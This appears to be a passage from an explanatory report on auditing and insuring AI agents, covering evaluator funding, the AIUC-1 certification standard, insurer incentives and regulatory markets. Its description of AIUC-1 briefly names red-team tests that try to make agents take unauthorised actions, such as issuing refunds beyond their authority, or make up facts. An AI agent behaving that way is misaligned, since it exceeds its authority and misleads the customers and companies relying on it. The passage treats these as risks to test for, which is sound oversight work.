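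They also propose an oversight board for the auditors. Congress created one for American accounting in 2002, after scandals such as Enron. That board decides who can audit listed companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. But Congress still let companies choose their auditors and didn't require them to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported such a rule. An AI board could repeat a random sample of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If it only reviewed paperwork, it could miss invented results, as peer reviewers can with SOC 2 reports.

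The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. An auditor who reports that a powerful company's model is unsafe may be sued, and the fear of a lawsuit is another reason to be lenient. But the protection would have to exclude negligent work, or it would remove the kind of pressure that the French rulings against TÜV Rheinland created.

Payment isn't always a fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested OpenAI's models using credits that OpenAI paid for. These credits cover the cost of running the models, so METR can't keep them as profit. If they don't depend on what METR finds, they would pass California's test for payments. But an evaluator that can't work without a company's credits has something to lose by criticising the company, even if nobody threatens it. METR would be in a stronger position if it knew it could publish a damaging result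 and still test the next model.

In a policy proposal quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic recommends government money or "pooled funding" so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The proposal resembles Gujarat's central fund, and it comes from a company that would itself be audited. A pool could pay for METR's credits, but OpenAI would still control access to its models unless the law gave the evaluator a right to test them.

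## Certification tied to insurance: the AIUC-1 standard

An auditor with its own money at stake has a reason to be strict even when the client pays its fee. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, is applying this idea to AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. AIUC writes a standard called AIUC-1, certifies agents against it and sells insurance for the damage they cause.

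### When a certifier pays for its mistakes

Suppose a certifier earns *f* from an agent in fees and premiums, and would pay a share *s* of the loss *L* if the agent failed. If the chance of failure is *p*, certifying the agent is profitable on average only if

f > s × p × L

If *f* is $100,000 and *L* is $10 million, a certifier that bears the whole loss should refuse any agent with more than a 1 per cent chance of failure. One that bears a tenth of the loss can accept a chance of up to 10 per cent. One that bears none of it risks only its reputation.

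AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects agents that pass the audit to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. In Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025), Kvist cites older examples, including UL, which grew out of the insurance industry to test electrical appliances, and car insurers' crash tests.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has reported that drivers of cars it rated "good" in a frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated "poor". Careful drivers may prefer safer cars, which could explain part of the difference. The institute usually buys the cars it tests from dealers, while AIUC's clients pay to be certified, so the finding is better evidence for testing funded by insurers than for AIUC's business model.

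### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026, includes the text of the standard. It has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect inputs designed to manipulate the agent |
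| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive content and high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools beyond its authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Some requirements are optional. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, for example to check whether the agent makes up facts or takes unauthorised actions. A tester might try to get a customer-service agent to issue a refund it has no authority to give.

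ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement doesn't give the number they failed. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of an internal tool called aIQ Capture, and told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 3/*n*. With 900 tests, this limit is about 1 in 300, so an agent that handles 30,000 similar requests a month could still fail about 100 times. Most ordinary requests are easier than these tests, but an attacker can keep trying until something works.

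### Who tests, who audits and who accredits

AIUC helps the client fix gaps in its controls and then runs the technical tests itself, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that contributed to the standard. An outside auditor then examines the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. The technical tests take place every quarter and the review of controls every year.

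Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that specialises in IT, became the first accredited auditor in February. Coalfire (2026) and Sensiba have since announced provisional accreditation. Sensiba says the auditor must review the deployed agent's code, configuration and logs.

AIUC accredits these auditors itself, and the client chooses among them and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

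AIUC could give the same reply to defend testing controls that it helped the client build. The EU's Digital Services Act bars firms from auditing a platform's systems if they have sold it consulting on those systems. But a fire insurer that helps a factory install sprinklers also wants them to work, because it pays if the factory burns down. The strength of AIUC's defence therefore depends on how much of the losses it would bear itself.

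### Who holds a certificate

KPMG says the companies certified so far include Cursor, Harvey, Fin and Lovable. Lovable, whose software writes code for its users, is one of the companies that left Delve after the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports.

In October 2026, AIUC and the American accountants' institute AICPA launched a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell reports. Unlike AIUC, AICPA has a profession with rules on independence and a system of peer review. Whether this makes the certificate more reliable depends on whether peer reviewers also examine the AIUC-1 work and do it better than they did with SOC 2.

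### From certificate to insurance policy

ElevenLabs was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy can cover, for example, an agent that gives a customer wrong information. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that AIUC underwrites the risk and that customers who use a certified agent are covered through the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

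"Underwriting" can mean choosing and pricing risks or paying for them. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes another company in this market, which sells only AI liability insurance, as a managing general agent. Such agents typically price and sell policies for insurers, who pay most of the claims. ElevenLabs' announcement likewise credits "leading insurers" with offering the cover, but doesn't name them or state how much of a loss AIUC would bear. If AIUC's share is small, the insurers might eventually stop working with a lenient certifier, but probably only after losing money.

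Even an insurer that bears every claim can protect itself without being strict. It can raise the premium, refuse to cover certain kinds of harm or cap what it pays. A cap of $1 million on a possible loss of $10 million weakens its incentive to be strict as much as bearing only a tenth of the loss would.

### How far AIUC-1 covers fairness and transparency

AIUC-1 lists bias among the harmful outputs that a company must try to prevent and that outsiders must test for. It recommends that companies filter out biased statements, but says only that they "may" monitor for discriminatory patterns. It names ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about different groups, as an example of a benchmark for the outside tests.

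Suppose an agent shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and rejects the rest politely. A test for offensive language would find nothing wrong. The company could add unequal selection rates to its own list of risks so that the quarterly tests would cover them, but AIUC-1 doesn't set a maximum gap between the rates.

For transparency, AIUC-1 requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but publishing documents on how a model works and performs is optional. It also requires companies to limit public disclosure of details such as training data and performance figures, because attackers could use them. That is a sensible security rule, but researchers looking for bias need much of the same information. AIUC-1 is mainly a standard for security and reliability, and its certificate isn't evidence of fair treatment.

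### Harms that never become claims

Insurance gives a certifier a reason to prevent only those harms that lead to claims. Suppose a hiring agent unfairly rejects 10,000 people, who lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. If only one in a thousand finds out and wins compensation, the insurer pays $10,000 plus legal costs. If an agent instead sends $10 million to a fraudster, the company will probably notice quickly and claim for all of it.

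An insurer therefore has much more reason to check payment controls than selection rates. A class action on behalf of rejected applicants could change that if the policy covers discrimination. Stronger enforcement of discrimination law would give insurers more reason to care about fairness, so insurance is a poor substitute for enforcement.

AIUC has published no claims data showing whether certified agents cause smaller losses. ElevenLabs says the tests produce the risk profiles that insurers need. The tests can show how often an agent fails under test conditions, but insurers also need to know how often failures lead to claims and how much those claims cost.

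The standard has existed only since 2025, and it could take years to find out whether certification works. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group to detect the difference reliably within a year, by the formula used earlier for hiring audits. One in five policyholders has already filed an AI-related claim, according to *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026), but that figure doesn't show whether certified policyholders file fewer.

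### How other insurers treat AI

Other insurers disagree about whether to cover AI at all. Rosanes (2026) writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies weren't designed for AI agents, and that disputes over what they cover may already be forming. In November, the head of a trade body for London insurers described gaps in existing cover (Jones, 2026, *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*).

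Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million to insure the excluded risks. It plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Continuous monitoring could catch changes that AIUC's quarterly tests miss.

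Other insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. In September 2026, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy, after Beazley took a similar step (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). The change was part of a wider programme that CFC had announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

Many agents run on the same few models and can fail together, which is a good reason for caution. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, it can expect around ten claims and is very unlikely to face more than 25. If every agent depends on one model and a single flaw would make them all fail, the average is still ten, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims at once. Testing each agent separately may not reveal this danger.

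### Regulatory markets

AIUC chooses its own requirements, and no government holds it to a public goal. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed a system in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. AI developers would then buy regulatory services from one of them.

For hiring software, a government might set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. One private regulator could check the gap by rerunning stored applications, while another could monitor the software in use. The regulators would compete on things like cost and convenience, but Clark and Hadfield say they wouldn't compete on how well they achieved the public goals, because the government would hold all of them to the same outcomes.

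The main attraction is that private regulators could develop new methods faster than a government agency could. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that the approach won't always work but urge governments to add it to their options quickly. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a regulator would oversee.

Developers could choose the most lenient private regulator. The EU already designates private notified bodies that compete for manufacturers' business, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, let PIP keep its certificate for years. Clark and Hadfield rely on government oversight to prevent this, which requires officials to measure outcomes without depending on the regulators' own reports. California's SB 813 lets auditors propose their own benchmarks, so it omits much of this safeguard.

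### Rewarding regulators for vigilance

In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2023) studied how a government should reward private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, which assumes that companies and regulators tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to adjust to how much effort a regulator makes.

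Suppose, as a simplified example, that careful checking costs a regulator $200,000 a year and the government pays it $1 million for catching an unsafe company. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator is careful, a careful regulator catches nobody, so it spends $200,000 and earns no reward. Regulators therefore have a reason to stop checking carefully, and companies can then take more risks.

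Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With the same figures, a careful regulator keeps $800,000. If companies take advantage of a careless regulator, and the government discovers this with probability *q*, the careless regulator earns on average

$1 million × (1 − q)

Careful checking then pays better if *q* is above 20 per cent. This depends on the government finding out about missed failures, which is hard if the people harmed are job applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

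The required probability rises if companies reward leniency. If a careless regulator attracts an extra $500,000 in fees, *q* has to exceed 70 per cent before careful checking pays better. Assigning regulators at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would remove those extra fees. But companies could then no longer choose the regulator with the best methods, and that choice is supposed to drive innovation in a regulatory market.
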